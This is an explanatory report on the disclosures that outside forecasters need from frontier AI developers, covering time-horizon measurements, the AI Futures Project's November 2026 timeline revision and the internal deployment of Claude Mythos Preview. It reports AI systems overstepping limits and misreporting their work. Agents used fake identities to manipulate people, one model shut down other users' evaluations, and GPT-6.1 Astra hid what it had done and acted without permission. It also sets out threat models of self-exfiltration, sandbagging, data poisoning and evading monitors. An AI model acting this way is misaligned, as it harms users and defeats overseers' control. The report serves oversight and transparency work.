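# What outside analysts need AI developers to disclose in order to forecast risk

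## How outsiders forecast AI risk and what they can see

AI risk forecasters estimate how fast AI systems will improve and how likely they are to cause severe harm. Some forecasters work for the companies that build the systems. The others, called outside analysts here, are academics, forecasting groups, nonprofit evaluators and government officials. They study frontier developers, the few companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Outside analysts can test the models these companies sell, read what they publish and count the data centres they build. They cannot see unreleased models, research records or most internal incidents unless the company shares them or a law requires it to.

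### The risks, and two uses for information

The most familiar risk that analysts try to forecast is misuse, such as a person using a model to break into computer networks or develop a biological weapon. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) report in *International AI Safety Report 2026* that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices build such weapons.

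Loss of control is more disputed. ASIS International (2026), an association of security professionals, describes it as a situation in which at least one AI system operates beyond anyone's control and regaining control may be expensive or impossible. Some experts call this implausible, and others think it likely enough to plan for. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) grades scenarios by severity (how many people suffer, and how badly) and persistence (how hard it is to interrupt the harm). An agent that deletes a company's files until an engineer cuts its access would rank low on both scales. An agent that copied itself to machines its developer could not find would rank much higher on persistence.

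Automating AI research could also concentrate power. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) points out that if AI does the work of most researchers, a handful of people could decide what dangerous capabilities to build, with few checks from inside or outside the company.

Forecasters and overseers need different information about these risks. A forecaster wants information that would change a probability or a date. An overseer, who may be a regulator or a member of the company's own board, wants grounds to act, for instance by ordering a test or delaying a release. Chan and colleagues define oversight of AI research as understanding the process and exercising informed control over it. The share of a company's chips that goes to research could change a forecast substantially without giving a regulator grounds to act. The share of changes to training code that a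 human expert reviews is more likely to give a regulator grounds to act than to change a forecast much. A forecaster can also use a rounded figure that arrives three months late, which is often inadequate for an overseer. Both face what Bengio and colleagues call the "evidence dilemma". AI systems improve quickly while evidence about their risks emerges slowly, so acting early may entrench measures that do not work, and waiting may leave society exposed.

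### From computing power to harm

A forecast of AI risk usually follows a series of steps. Computing power and staff produce research progress, which leads to more capable models. People then use these models inside and outside the company that developed them. Safeguards may fail, and harm may follow. An error in forecasting an early step affects the forecast of every later step.

Analysts measure computing power, or compute, in arithmetic operations, money or chip-hours (ten thousand chips running for a day supply 240,000 chip-hours). Outsiders can see total compute fairly well. Epoch AI, a research group, maintains public databases of chip sales, data centres and AI companies. Outsiders know much less about compute allocation, meaning how a developer divides its compute among research experiments, final training runs, internal use and service to customers. Two companies with equal numbers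 of chips will advance at different speeds if one uses most of its chips to answer customers' questions and the other uses most of its chips for experiments. Chan and colleagues think outsiders can begin to estimate compute allocation and the number of researchers from public sources. They also list compute allocation among the figures that companies might report to governments in confidence.

It is harder to observe how much progress those inputs produce. Research acceleration is how many times faster AI progress is than it was in some earlier period, or than it would be without help from AI, and the figure depends heavily on what counts as progress. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), Ajeya Cotra of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, treats a model's capability as the product of its training compute and "compute multipliers", the improvements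 in algorithms that make each unit of compute go further. If capabilities start to advance twice as fast while training compute grows at its old rate, algorithms must supply all the extra speed. They must improve three times as fast as before if they had supplied half of the earlier progress, or two and a half times as fast if they had supplied two thirds.

Researchers improve algorithms using their own labour and compute for experiments. In a simple economic model where the two matter equally, the pace of discovery rises with the square root of labour, so tripling the pace without more experiment compute takes nine times the labour. Allowing for uncertainty, Cotra estimates that algorithms improve two to three times faster and that effective labour initially increases four to nine times. A company could truthfully report "twofold" or "ninefold" acceleration for the same month, depending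 on what it measured. To convert one figure into the other, an analyst needs to know how much past progress came from algorithms and how much compute the experiments use. The company has the best evidence on both.

Developers publish indirect measures of this link. Anthropic reported in *When AI builds itself* that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but added that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. OpenAI has released comparable figures. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) considers both companies' data valuable but finds that they don't cover whether staff still understand the work or give a threshold at which either company would limit automation.

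Outsiders can see capabilities best, because anyone can pay for access to a released model and test it. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models tasks from Epoch AI's own work and found that none met the standard the group sets for its employees. But many forecasts rely on METR's time horizon, which is the length of task a model can complete at a stated success rate, usually 50%. Length is measured by the time a skilled person needs. A model with a two-hour time horizon has a roughly even chance of completing a task that takes a professional two hours, though the model itself may finish much faster.

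METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method. METR hires professionals to attempt tasks in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, averages the times of those who succeed, and runs the model six times on each task. It then fits an S-shaped curve, p = 1 / (1 + e^−(a − b·log t)), where p is the chance that the model succeeds on a task that takes a person time t, and a and b are the values that best fit the results. The 50% time horizon is the t at which p = 0.5, which occurs when log t = a/b. Success rates vary widely among tasks of similar length. OpenAI's GPT-5 had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of around that length, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

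The figure is also less firm than it looks. When METR enlarged its set of tasks in January 2026, it had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and estimated the others (*Time Horizon 1.1*, 2026). Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, refitted the data with a more flexible curve and found that tasks between 2 and 30 minutes long are nearly equally difficult for AI. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although each is a tenfold rise.

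A single new measurement can overturn a forecast. In January 2026, Cotra's median guess for the longest time horizon at the end of the year was 24 hours. By early March, in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) judged her forecasts much too conservative. METR had by then estimated a time horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, a new Anthropic model, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. By November, according to Faisal (2026) in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, METR's newest measurements showed recent models finishing tasks that take a person about a working week. That is near 40 hours, and Cotra had given only a one-in-five chance that the longest time horizon would exceed 40 hours. In METR's own account of those measurements, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) add that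 the capabilities are getting harder to measure.

A score also reflects capability elicitation, testers' efforts to get the most out of a model through tools, prompts, further training, repeated attempts and spending. When METR ran the same tasks through two testing systems, OpenAI's o3 model scored 94 minutes on one and 78 on the other. Readers of a company's own scores therefore need to know how hard its testers tried. They would naturally look in the system card, the document a developer publishes with a model to describe its tests and safeguards, but it may be late or missing. Transformer's *We need to know what’s happening with AI* criticized Google in 2025 for releasing Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks before publishing the model's safety results, and OpenAI for issuing no system card for GPT-4.1.

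Internal deployment, a developer's use of a model for its own work, may leave no public trace, whereas customers' use leaves at least some. One example is an engineer having a model write the code that will train its successor. Some authors reserve the term for models that only the company can use, but *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues, 2026) also includes released models, since these may do equally sensitive work. METR argued in January 2025 that a model can endanger the public before release, because thieves may steal it, employees may misuse it, or it may pursue unintended goals while working on the company's systems. Tests run just before release come too late for any of these. Developers describe internal use in general terms. OpenAI, for instance, has disclosed that its researchers used its coding agent to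 monitor and debug a training run. Companies know how long their models work without human steering and how much of the output anyone checks, but outsiders mostly do not.

Companies describe the kinds of monitoring they use as safeguards but rarely show how well it performs under attack. Charnock and colleagues cite David Rein, a METR researcher who spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found several new weaknesses. No one could have found them by reading a public description. Bengio and colleagues also report that models now distinguish tests from real use more often, which makes pre-release tests a weaker guide to how models will behave after release.

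Some developers now publish periodic risk reports, in which they argue for an assessment of how much risk their models pose and give supporting evidence. When a report includes that evidence, outsiders can dispute the argument. METR (2026) reviewed the part about AI research in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because it relied on a small staff survey.

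An incident is an event in which an AI system caused harm or acted outside its authority. *AI Agents Are Not Going "Rogue"* (Moody, 2026) describes one at the UK's AI Security Institute, where agents in a cybersecurity test created fake human identities and used them to manipulate people. A near miss is an incident that could have caused harm but did not, such as an agent obtaining a hospital's network password without permission and never using it. To estimate how often safeguards fail, a forecaster needs to know about both near misses and harmful incidents, and how much use produced them. Most of this information is in company logs.

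### How information leaves a company

Apart from leaks, information reaches outsiders through three channels. One is publication, which lets anyone check the reasoning. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that evaluators should publish their evidence along with their verdicts. She says that scientists outside the companies face a "massive information asymmetry", and that without the evidence nobody can tell a rigorous evaluator from an overly friendly one. She adds that rival companies learn about each other's work mainly from public documents, because sharing details privately is legally and socially difficult. This is helpful when the documents describe a safety technique, but a company that publishes a faster way to train models gives its rivals an advantage it could have kept.

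A confidential report to a regulator can contain details that no company would publish. Laws in California and New York already require such reports in some form. Chan and colleagues suggest that these reports cover compute allocation, incidents in which AI systems subvert human control, and the use of AI in high-stakes decisions, possibly as industry-wide totals. Forecasters outside government gain little unless the regulator publishes some of what it learns. Charnock and colleagues concede that a report is hard to verify without access to the company's systems.

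Giving an outside evaluator access partly solves the verification problem. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) came from an exercise of this kind, in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part. An embedded evaluator goes further and works with the developer's staff, records or internal systems, as a METR team began to do at Anthropic in October 2026. The public then depends on what the evaluator is allowed to repeat. When METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, it saw five passages that the company redacted, or removed, from the public version. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) cautions that most outside assessments still rest on public information. Developers who grant access usually do so through individual contracts whose terms the public seldom sees, and they can influence what the assessors examine and publish.

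### Why developers withhold information

The most obvious reason developers withhold information is to protect trade secrets. Charnock and colleagues accept that details of compute allocation could expose a company's research strategy, or alert competitors to a new training run long before release. Developers also have security concerns, since a precise description of a monitoring system helps anyone trying to evade it, including a misaligned model. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives both reasons, citing information useful to malicious actors and commercially sensitive facts about compute and training. Developers also say that disclosure would help rivals go faster. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic says it redacted confidential information that "could accelerate other AI developers". Charnock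 and colleagues add that news of one company moving compute into automated research may push its competitors to do the same. They also suspect that companies are reluctant to reveal weak safeguards. A delay or a rounded figure can protect many trade secrets, and an evaluator can examine a safeguard without publishing its design. Neither approach does much to prevent racing, because rivals would react to the headline figure itself.

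## What one published forecast depended on: the AI Futures Project in November 2026

On November 10, 2026, the AI Futures Project moved its forecast dates for very capable AI forward by a year or more, mainly because of what an evaluator had found inside a single company. This group of forecasters is best known for *AI 2027*, an April 2025 scenario in which AI goes from automating all coding to superintelligence during 2027. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) predicts that a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) will probably arrive in 2027 unless someone deliberately slows development. SAR is roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than employ the world's best human researchers without any AI. The update also gives a 35 to 65% chance that Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI), which would outperform top human experts at virtually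 all tasks, will arrive before 2028.

The AI Futures Project publishes its forecasting model, the dates it previously forecast and its reasons for changing them. Outsiders can therefore trace more easily than with most forecasts which information changed the result.

### How the forecasting model works

The AI Futures Model simulates a feedback loop. Computing power and research staff produce better algorithms, which raise "effective compute", meaning training compute scaled up to account for gains from algorithms. With more effective compute, AI systems can do more of a company's coding and get better at choosing which experiments to run ("research taste"). Both speed up the search for better algorithms. Each author supplies a range of plausible values for the uncertain inputs, and the program runs the loop many times with values from those ranges to produce a spread of dates.

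The forecasters also have to decide how capable an AI system must be to take over a company's coding. They call this milestone Automated Coder, the point at which the leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. At first they tied it to METR's time horizon. Time horizons are public, but nobody knows which one corresponds to an Automated Coder, or whether any finite one does. In August 2026, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) added two alternatives. One is the leading AI company's revenue. The other, which the forecasters trust most, is coding uplift, or how many times faster engineers work with AI than without it.

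A simplified version of the uplift method has only three inputs. It assumes that the amount by which uplift exceeds 1 doubles at a steady rate. If *u* is uplift today, *U* is the uplift at which an Automated Coder arrives and *d* is the doubling time, the wait is

*d* × log₂((*U* − 1) / (*u* − 1)).

Daniel Kokotajlo, a co-author and former OpenAI researcher, entered a current uplift of 2, an uplift of 20 at the milestone, and a doubling time of five months. With these inputs, the milestone arrives about 21 months after August 2026, in May 2028.

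Outsiders can check very little of this. Kokotajlo's figure of 2 is a compromise between several sources. A METR study found an uplift of 1.04 to 1.2, which METR considers too low because people who expected AI to help were less likely to take part. In an April 2026 survey, Anthropic's staff estimated their own uplift at about 4. The doubling time also comes from Anthropic's surveys, in which reported uplift rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months. Taken literally, that implies a doubling time of about two months. The authors lengthened it to three and a half months because Anthropic's newest model at the time was unusually strong, and Kokotajlo chose five months partly out of deference to other researchers. The 20 is also a judgement. The full forecasting model gives 32 in the median case, and the authors think the true figure is a little lower.

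Replacing Kokotajlo's 2 with the Anthropic survey's 4, and changing nothing else, moves the forecast arrival of an Automated Coder to September 2027. Using 1.2, the top of METR's range, moves it to May 2029.

Revenue is easier for outsiders to track. It has grown about tenfold for every 15 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many tests. But the forecasters have to guess how much revenue would accompany an Automated Coder. They also acknowledge that revenue depends on a company's profit margins and on how much of its compute it devotes to serving customers.

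### What changed between August and November

In August, Kokotajlo's median date for an Automated Coder was November 2027, Brendan Halstead's was January 2029 and Eli Lifland's was January 2030. Kokotajlo gave even odds that SAR, a harder milestone, would arrive before 2029. By November, all three thought SAR was likely to arrive in 2027. Kokotajlo's date for SAR had moved by about a year. Lifland's had moved by at least two, because in August he hadn't expected even an Automated Coder until January 2030.

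Little in the public record had suggested that progress was ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated that measurable indicators were progressing at roughly 65% of the scenario's pace, and they later raised this to about 75%. The August update put the figure at 70 to 90%, and uplift was among the indicators that lagged most.

The November figure came from METR, which examined Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its staff. METR estimated that scores on a combined index of tests had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, and guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. According to the Chinese news report *前OpenAI研究员改口* (凤凰网, 2026), the public version omits the specific evidence for METR's view that changes in the growth of training compute cannot explain the acceleration.

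From METR's findings, Lifland and colleagues estimated that AI was making progress 1.7 times as fast as its historical rate. Adding 80% of the extra 0.9 to 1 gives nearly the same answer, 1.72. If METR had guessed 50% instead of 80%, the same calculation would give 1.45. The input that changed the forecast most was therefore partly a measurement that outsiders could not repeat and partly a guess.

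The result surprised the forecasters, because less than three months earlier even Kokotajlo's version of the model had given under a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress by 1.7 times or more in November 2026. They kept the model and its ranges, discarded the simulated histories that did not match the new estimate, and got a median SAR date of February 2027 from the rest. When they also required a speed-up of 1.2 in May 2026, the dates moved later, because most of the histories they had kept showed faster growth than that.

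This procedure is sound if the model is right and events have followed one of its less likely paths. But a result to which the model gave such a low probability is also evidence that the model is wrong. The authors looked for a fault in the model and reached no strong conclusion. They also used several simpler methods, which depend on METR's estimate to varying degrees.

| Method | Date for SAR | What it relies on |
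|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Model, keeping only histories with a 1.7-fold speed-up | February 2027 | METR's assessment |
| Straight-line extrapolation of research taste | July or September 2027 | The recent pace of AI progress |
| Extrapolation of the speed-up gained per point of capability | July or December 2027 | An assumption that all the speed-up came in the past year (July), or staff self-reports (December) |
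| Extrapolation of how much research Anthropic has automated | Late 2027 | A graph that Anthropic released |
| A toy model of AI improving itself | Some time in 2027 | An assumption that better software alone can sustain accelerating progress |
| Extrapolation of how much AI speeds up researchers' work | Mid-2028 | Staff self-reports |

The AI Futures Project calls METR's report the "single biggest source" of its change of mind. Without it, Anthropic's automation graph would still have pointed to late 2027, and the self-reports to mid-2028. Both dates are earlier than the even-odds date Kokotajlo gave in August. But these methods also depend on what people inside AI companies choose to report about their own work, so the forecast would not have been based on public measurements even without METR's estimate.

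The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, thinks the forecasters should have changed their forecast months earlier, because Anthropic and OpenAI had already been describing the same acceleration. He puts the probability of SAR in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. The group's own record partly supports his criticism, since its dates had moved a long way before METR's assessment existed. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo's median for an Automated Coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in about three months. But companies have commercial reasons to describe their progress generously, so it was not obviously a mistake to discount their statements until an outsider had seen the data.

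Mowshowitz reports that many other people revised their dates in response to METR's assessment. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, for instance, now expects superintelligence by 2030. Their agreement adds little evidence, because they are all relying on METR's look inside one company.

### Putting a number on a disclosure

Forecasters can use the Brier score to compare the value of different disclosures. The score is the squared difference between the probability given to an event and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Someone who gave 80% to an event scores 0.04 if it happens and 0.64 if it doesn't, so lower is better. If a forecaster is well calibrated, meaning that events given 80% happen 80% of the time, the expected score for a probability *p* is *p*(1 − *p*).

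Suppose a forecaster gives SAR a 50% chance of arriving by some date. Her expected error is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. A company is about to disclose a figure that she thinks is equally likely to move her forecast to 80% or to 20%. Either way, her expected error will fall to 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16. The disclosure is worth the difference, 0.09.

That difference equals the variance of her revised probability, since each possible revised probability is 0.3 away from her original one and 0.3² = 0.09. The same rule holds for any consistent forecaster, because her current probability *p* must equal the average of the probabilities *q* she might hold after the disclosure. Her expected error therefore falls from *p* − *p*² to *p* − E[*q*²], where E means the average over the possible results. The difference, E[*q*²] − *p*², is the variance of *q*.

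Because the rule squares each movement, large revisions count for much more than small ones. A disclosure that would move the same forecaster only to 55% or 45% is worth 0.0025, or one thirty-sixth as much. A disclosure that will probably turn up nothing can still be valuable. Suppose she gives a serious accident a 10% chance, and a company's incident records have a 10% chance of raising her estimate to 55% and a 90% chance of lowering it to 5%. Reading the records cuts her expected error by a quarter, from 0.09 to 0.0675.

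The calculation assumes that the forecaster interprets the disclosure correctly. If she moves from 50% to 80% because of a worthless staff survey, and the true chance is still 50%, her expected error rises from 0.25 to 0.34. This increase is as large as the decrease she would have gotten from the informative figure, so it matters who has checked a number as well as whether it is public.

A forecaster can also undervalue a disclosure because she is wrong about what it will contain. For example, she might give SAR a 30% chance by the end of 2027 and see a 4% chance that the disclosure contains a finding that would raise her estimate to 75%. By the formula, she would value the disclosure at less than 0.01 and might not ask for it. The AI Futures Project was in a similar position in August. Estimates of a disclosure's value should therefore draw on people who disagree about what a company's records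 contain.

The score measures accuracy only, so it gives no credit to facts that help an overseer act without changing a forecast.

### Whether new data would settle the disagreement

Forecasters often disagree more about models and assumptions than about data, so a new figure from a company may change few minds. The August forecasts seem to show this, since the three authors used the same forecasting model and much the same evidence, yet their medians for an Automated Coder were 26 months apart. Lifland said he lengthened his dates to allow for unknown mistakes in the model and shortages of training data. Halstead thought that faults in AI systems' judgement and alignment might hold back automation even as the systems' technical skill grew. Readers have also confused the authors' views. According to the AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI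 2027*, several newspapers implied that a prediction on the model's website was Kokotajlo's when it used Lifland's values.

In November, however, one new estimate was enough to bring all the authors' SAR forecasts to 2027. They write together and may influence one another, but Lifland could hardly have moved his forecast so far if the earlier date of 2030 had depended mainly on untestable assumptions.

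Davidson (2026), writing from outside the group in *Updates from METR report*, found the evidence less conclusive. He moved strongly towards thinking that AI will soon automate AI research, but only moderately towards thinking that progress will then keep accelerating until it reaches superintelligence. He reasons that if progress has doubled in speed mostly through extra AI labour, a shortage of compute for experiments cannot be as severe a limit as some economists have argued, though it could still become a severe limit later.

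Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, at first largely endorsed METR's findings but then grew doubtful. He points out that people who expect superintelligence to take a long time mostly dispute the step from SAR to TED-AI. They think an AI that excels at AI research would still need data from other fields that is slow to collect. METR's assessment has no bearing on that step.

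Two forecasters might both give SAR a 50% chance by a certain date, and both move to 80% or 20% after a disclosure. If the first thinks SAR would lead to TED-AI by that date with 90% probability, and the second thinks 20%, the first one's forecast for TED-AI would move from 45% to 72% or 18%, and the second's from 10% to 16% or 4%. By the Brier calculation, the disclosure would improve the first forecaster's expected score on TED-AI about twenty times as much as the second's.

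Yet some of Tadepalli's other doubts concern facts that the companies know. METR found that faster growth in training compute was not a large part of the explanation, but it did not rule out faster growth in the compute used for experiments. Tadepalli thinks such growth is very likely, since a company whose researchers become more productive has good reason to give them more chips. He cites a model by Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, in which doubling the usual growth rate of experimental compute would by itself make progress 1.24 times as fast. That would leave a factor of only about 1.5 for everything else, including AI.

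He also doubts that AI makes Anthropic's researchers seven times as fast, a figure he used in his earlier analysis. In the same model, a sevenfold speed-up implies that Anthropic would rather lose 98% of its researchers than give up its best AI systems. OpenAI asked its researchers what they would sacrifice to keep frontier AI rather than return to an older model, and their answers implied a speed-up of about 1.3. The surveys covered different companies and asked different questions, so the gap may be partly real. Anthropic could narrow the gap by asking its own staff OpenAI's question, and it already knows how fast its experimental compute has grown.

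## Models used inside a company before the public hears of them: Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic's staff began using an early version of Claude Mythos Preview on February 24, 2026, six weeks before the company announced it. During those weeks, anyone extrapolating from released models started from Claude Opus 4.6. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview, the new model was substantially more capable in software engineering, research assistance and several other areas than any model the company had trained before.

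### From first internal use to restricted release

Early signs during training suggested that Claude Mythos Preview would be very capable, so for the first time Anthropic kept a new model out of its internal coding agents until staff had spent 24 hours checking its alignment. Staff could start using earlier models as soon as tests run during training suggested that a version was ready. A small group tried Mythos Preview while specialists ran about a dozen checks in parallel. They replayed a week of real requests from internal coding work, looked for signs that the model was deliberately underperforming on tests of dangerous abilities, and tried to get it to steal its own weights, the numbers needed to run a copy. They found no evidence of coherent misaligned goals, and Anthropic's research leaders reviewed their recommendation before allowing wider use.

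Anthropic announced the model on April 7 but withheld it from general release, largely because of its hacking ability. It gave selected organisations access so they could find and fix flaws in important software. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Limits Mythos Model Release in Bid to Stave Off Hacks* (2026) names Amazon, Apple, Microsoft and Cisco among them. Roughly 50 organisations had access at first, and about 150 more were due to join from June 2, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). VibeCodeHQ's *Anthropic Just Launched Project Glasswing With Claude Mythos* (2026) mentions leaked material that had hinted at the model about two weeks before the announcement.

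| Date in 2026 | What happened | What someone watching only public releases would have believed |
|---|---|---|
| February 24 | Anthropic's staff start using an early version | Opus 4.6 is Anthropic's most capable model |
| The following weeks | Staff come to use the model widely | The same |
| About March 24 | Leaked material hints at a new model | The same, unless they saw the leak |
| April 7 | Anthropic announces the model and gives about 50 organisations access | Opus 4.6 is still the best Anthropic model on general sale, though anyone who reads the announcement learns of a stronger one |

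With steady progress, a six-week lag would distort a forecast only slightly. If the quantity of interest doubles every five months, as Kokotajlo assumed for the extra speed that AI gives engineers, it grows by about 21% in six weeks. A six-month lag would distort the forecast much more, because the same quantity would grow 2.3-fold. OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for roughly that long before launch, according to Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues (2026) in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*. Delaney and colleagues think the internal period has since shortened, although outsiders often don't know how long it lasts.

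Anthropic found that Mythos Preview's gains were above the previous trend. It attributed them to causes other than AI speeding up its research, but said it was less confident in that conclusion than it had been for any earlier model. A forecaster would have wanted to know about these gains in February. When Cotra revised her forecasts in early March, the newest public measurement was of Opus 4.6, but Anthropic's staff already had Mythos Preview.

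Anthropic's February risk report also left out Mythos Preview. The most capable model it covered was Opus 4.6. That month, the company adopted a new version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, its voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risk. Charnock and colleagues note that under this version, risk reports cover internal models that may pose risks beyond those of public ones. Staff had barely begun to use Mythos Preview in February, so Anthropic may not yet have decided whether the model met that condition. Readers could not tell from the report that the company had this decision to make.

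### The model OpenAI shelved

On September 28, 2026, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had scrapped the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after its researchers raised safety concerns. OpenAI confirmed the decision the same day, according to *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026).

*OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026), the Journal's story, includes an interview with Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems. She said the model was worse than its predecessor in two areas. It was not always honest with users about what it had done, and it went ahead with tasks without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools even when that might be unsafe. It was better than OpenAI's earlier models at finishing difficult tasks without human help.

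OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in early September and no successor in October, although it had a more capable model that behaved worse. Someone watching only public releases might have concluded that progress had slowed. For forecasting loss of control, greater capability combined with worse behavior is more informative than another rise in test scores, but release decisions filter out this kind of evidence. If a company trained ten models, found that three had become less honest, and released only the other seven, outsiders would see no decline in honesty.

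OpenAI had been more forthcoming a month earlier, in August. It told Axios (*OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, 2026) that it could not rule out "critical" hacking abilities in its forthcoming Astra model, and that it was pausing internal activities that did not meet stricter security requirements. A company can evidently discuss an unreleased model while still testing it. Such statements are also useful after a cancellation, because employees may still use a model that the company has decided not to sell.

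### What a model can reach inside the company

Customers can give a model access to their own files and accounts, but a developer can also give it access to the systems that produce the next model. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) calls this kind of use "privileged application" and gives automating AI research as its main example. The paper also points out that an internal version may have different safeguards and permissions from the version on sale.

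Anthropic uses Mythos Preview heavily for coding and for generating data, and it works in research, model training, security and the safeguards on the company's products, sometimes with little human interaction. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) considers six ways in which a misaligned model in that position could do lasting harm:

- doing poor work across safety research in general
- undermining particular safety projects
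- planting hidden weaknesses in code for later models to exploit
- corrupting the data used to train those models
- copying itself out of the company and operating on its own
- running inside the company without authorisation

Claude Mythos Preview cannot manage access controls, but Anthropic concluded that the model still had the opportunity to attempt most of these actions. The company's case for safety therefore depends on evidence that the model would not try, and that monitoring and security would stop it if it did. Anthropic judged the overall risk very low, but higher than for its earlier models.

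A model's faults can spread further when the company uses it to write training data. Faulty code written for a customer affects that customer and whoever relies on the code, but a successor trained on faulty examples may learn the fault, and every copy of that successor will then have it. The successor may in turn write training examples for the next model. Few people outside the company would have any chance of noticing until a product misbehaved, and they might not notice even then.

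Stix and colleagues focus on two outcomes. In one, a company automates its research with a model that covertly pursues its own goals and gains resources and influence over later systems. In the other, the model follows instructions, and the company's progress accelerates so much, out of public view, that it accumulates power which democratic institutions are unprepared to check. They expect companies to have growing reasons to keep their best systems private, since a model that speeds up research is worth more to its owner if competitors can't buy it. Anthropic's decision to restrict access to Mythos Preview doesn't confirm this prediction, because the company gave hacking risk as its main reason.

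A developer also knows least about its model during the first weeks of internal use. Anthropic recorded a few dozen significant incidents during internal use of Mythos Preview, nearly all of them with early versions. In one, a researcher asked the model to stop a single evaluation, and it shut down every other user's similar evaluations. The 24-hour review had not caught the most worrying behaviour. Automated tests were poor at imitating very long working sessions, a small group could not reproduce the variety of real use, and the one-day limit encouraged staff to look for blatant failures. Anthropic acknowledged that when it first deployed the early versions, it had not known how much risk they posed. It still considers the review worthwhile and plans to repeat it.

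### What companies said in 2025

In a 2025 survey, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from powerful technologies, asked AI companies whether outside safety tests came before or after broad internal deployment. Its table of answers lists OpenAI, xAI, Z.ai, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. One company said before and one said after. A third said that all outside tests came first only for hacking, scheming and situational awareness (a model's grasp of its own circumstances, such as whether it is being tested). The other two gave no answer.

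Only three companies answered when the institute asked how much safety testing they required before broad internal deployment. One had no formal requirements for managing the risks, and one applied the same requirements as for external release. OpenAI replied that models at the "Critical" level of its safety framework, or forecast to reach it, would need extra safeguards during development whether or not it released them. It said it had no such models.

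Four companies answered a question about specific safeguards. Two said they let only staff with a legitimate research need use "helpful-only" models, which lack the usual refusals. One of these two also kept logs of internal use for at least 30 days, and the other applied protections against misuse while its models were running. A third company wrote that its safeguards varied with the product and the type of harm, and OpenAI referred to its earlier reply. No company ticked the options for analysing all internal interactions or for monitoring them live.

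OpenAI's reply was out of date within a year. GPT-6 Astra was the first model OpenAI placed at its critical level for cybersecurity, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). By then OpenAI had also begun to monitor everything Astra and similar models did internally, including their written reasoning, and had introduced an alignment evaluation that could block a model before staff used it. An annual survey would have missed most of these changes as they happened, so outsiders need updates when the models change.

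### Two proposals for regular reports

Charnock and colleagues propose a list of questions about any model that does "privileged tasks", meaning work that materially shapes a developer's research, development or operational infrastructure.

The questions on capabilities cover how internal models relate to public ones, how internal models score on tests of AI research skill, and where the two differ in ability. They also cover what share of the computing used to run models internally goes to those that do privileged work. The questions on usage cover which tasks the models perform, how long they work without human steering, and what proportion of changes to the training pipeline a human expert reviews. Those on safety mitigations cover the safeguards, attempts to defeat them, and the results of tests for misalignment. Those on governance cover prohibited uses, rules for staff, how often the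 company reviews its practices, and roughly how many employees have access.

They suggest that a company unwilling to answer every question start with four: which worrying behaviours it monitors and how it would respond to them, how its internal models differ in ability from its public ones, what safeguards exist, and how much of the training pipeline experts review.

Delaney and colleagues want a company to make a safety case, an argument that the internal use of its models is acceptably safe. The company would have to address two threats: a model that misbehaves on its own initiative, and an employee or contractor who misuses or steals a model. For each, it would consider means, motive and opportunity.

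| | A model that misbehaves | A malicious insider |
|---|---|---|
| Means | Test scores; share of real engineering tasks it can complete; ability to hide its reasoning | How much more help it gives with weapons or hacking than public models do |
| Motive | Behaviour when it appears to be unobserved; cheating on tasks; a log of misbehaviour | Background checks; breaches of security rules |
| Opportunity | Permissions; share of AI-written code merged without review; how often monitors catch known bad behaviour | Number of people at each level of access; logging; security tests that simulate an insider |

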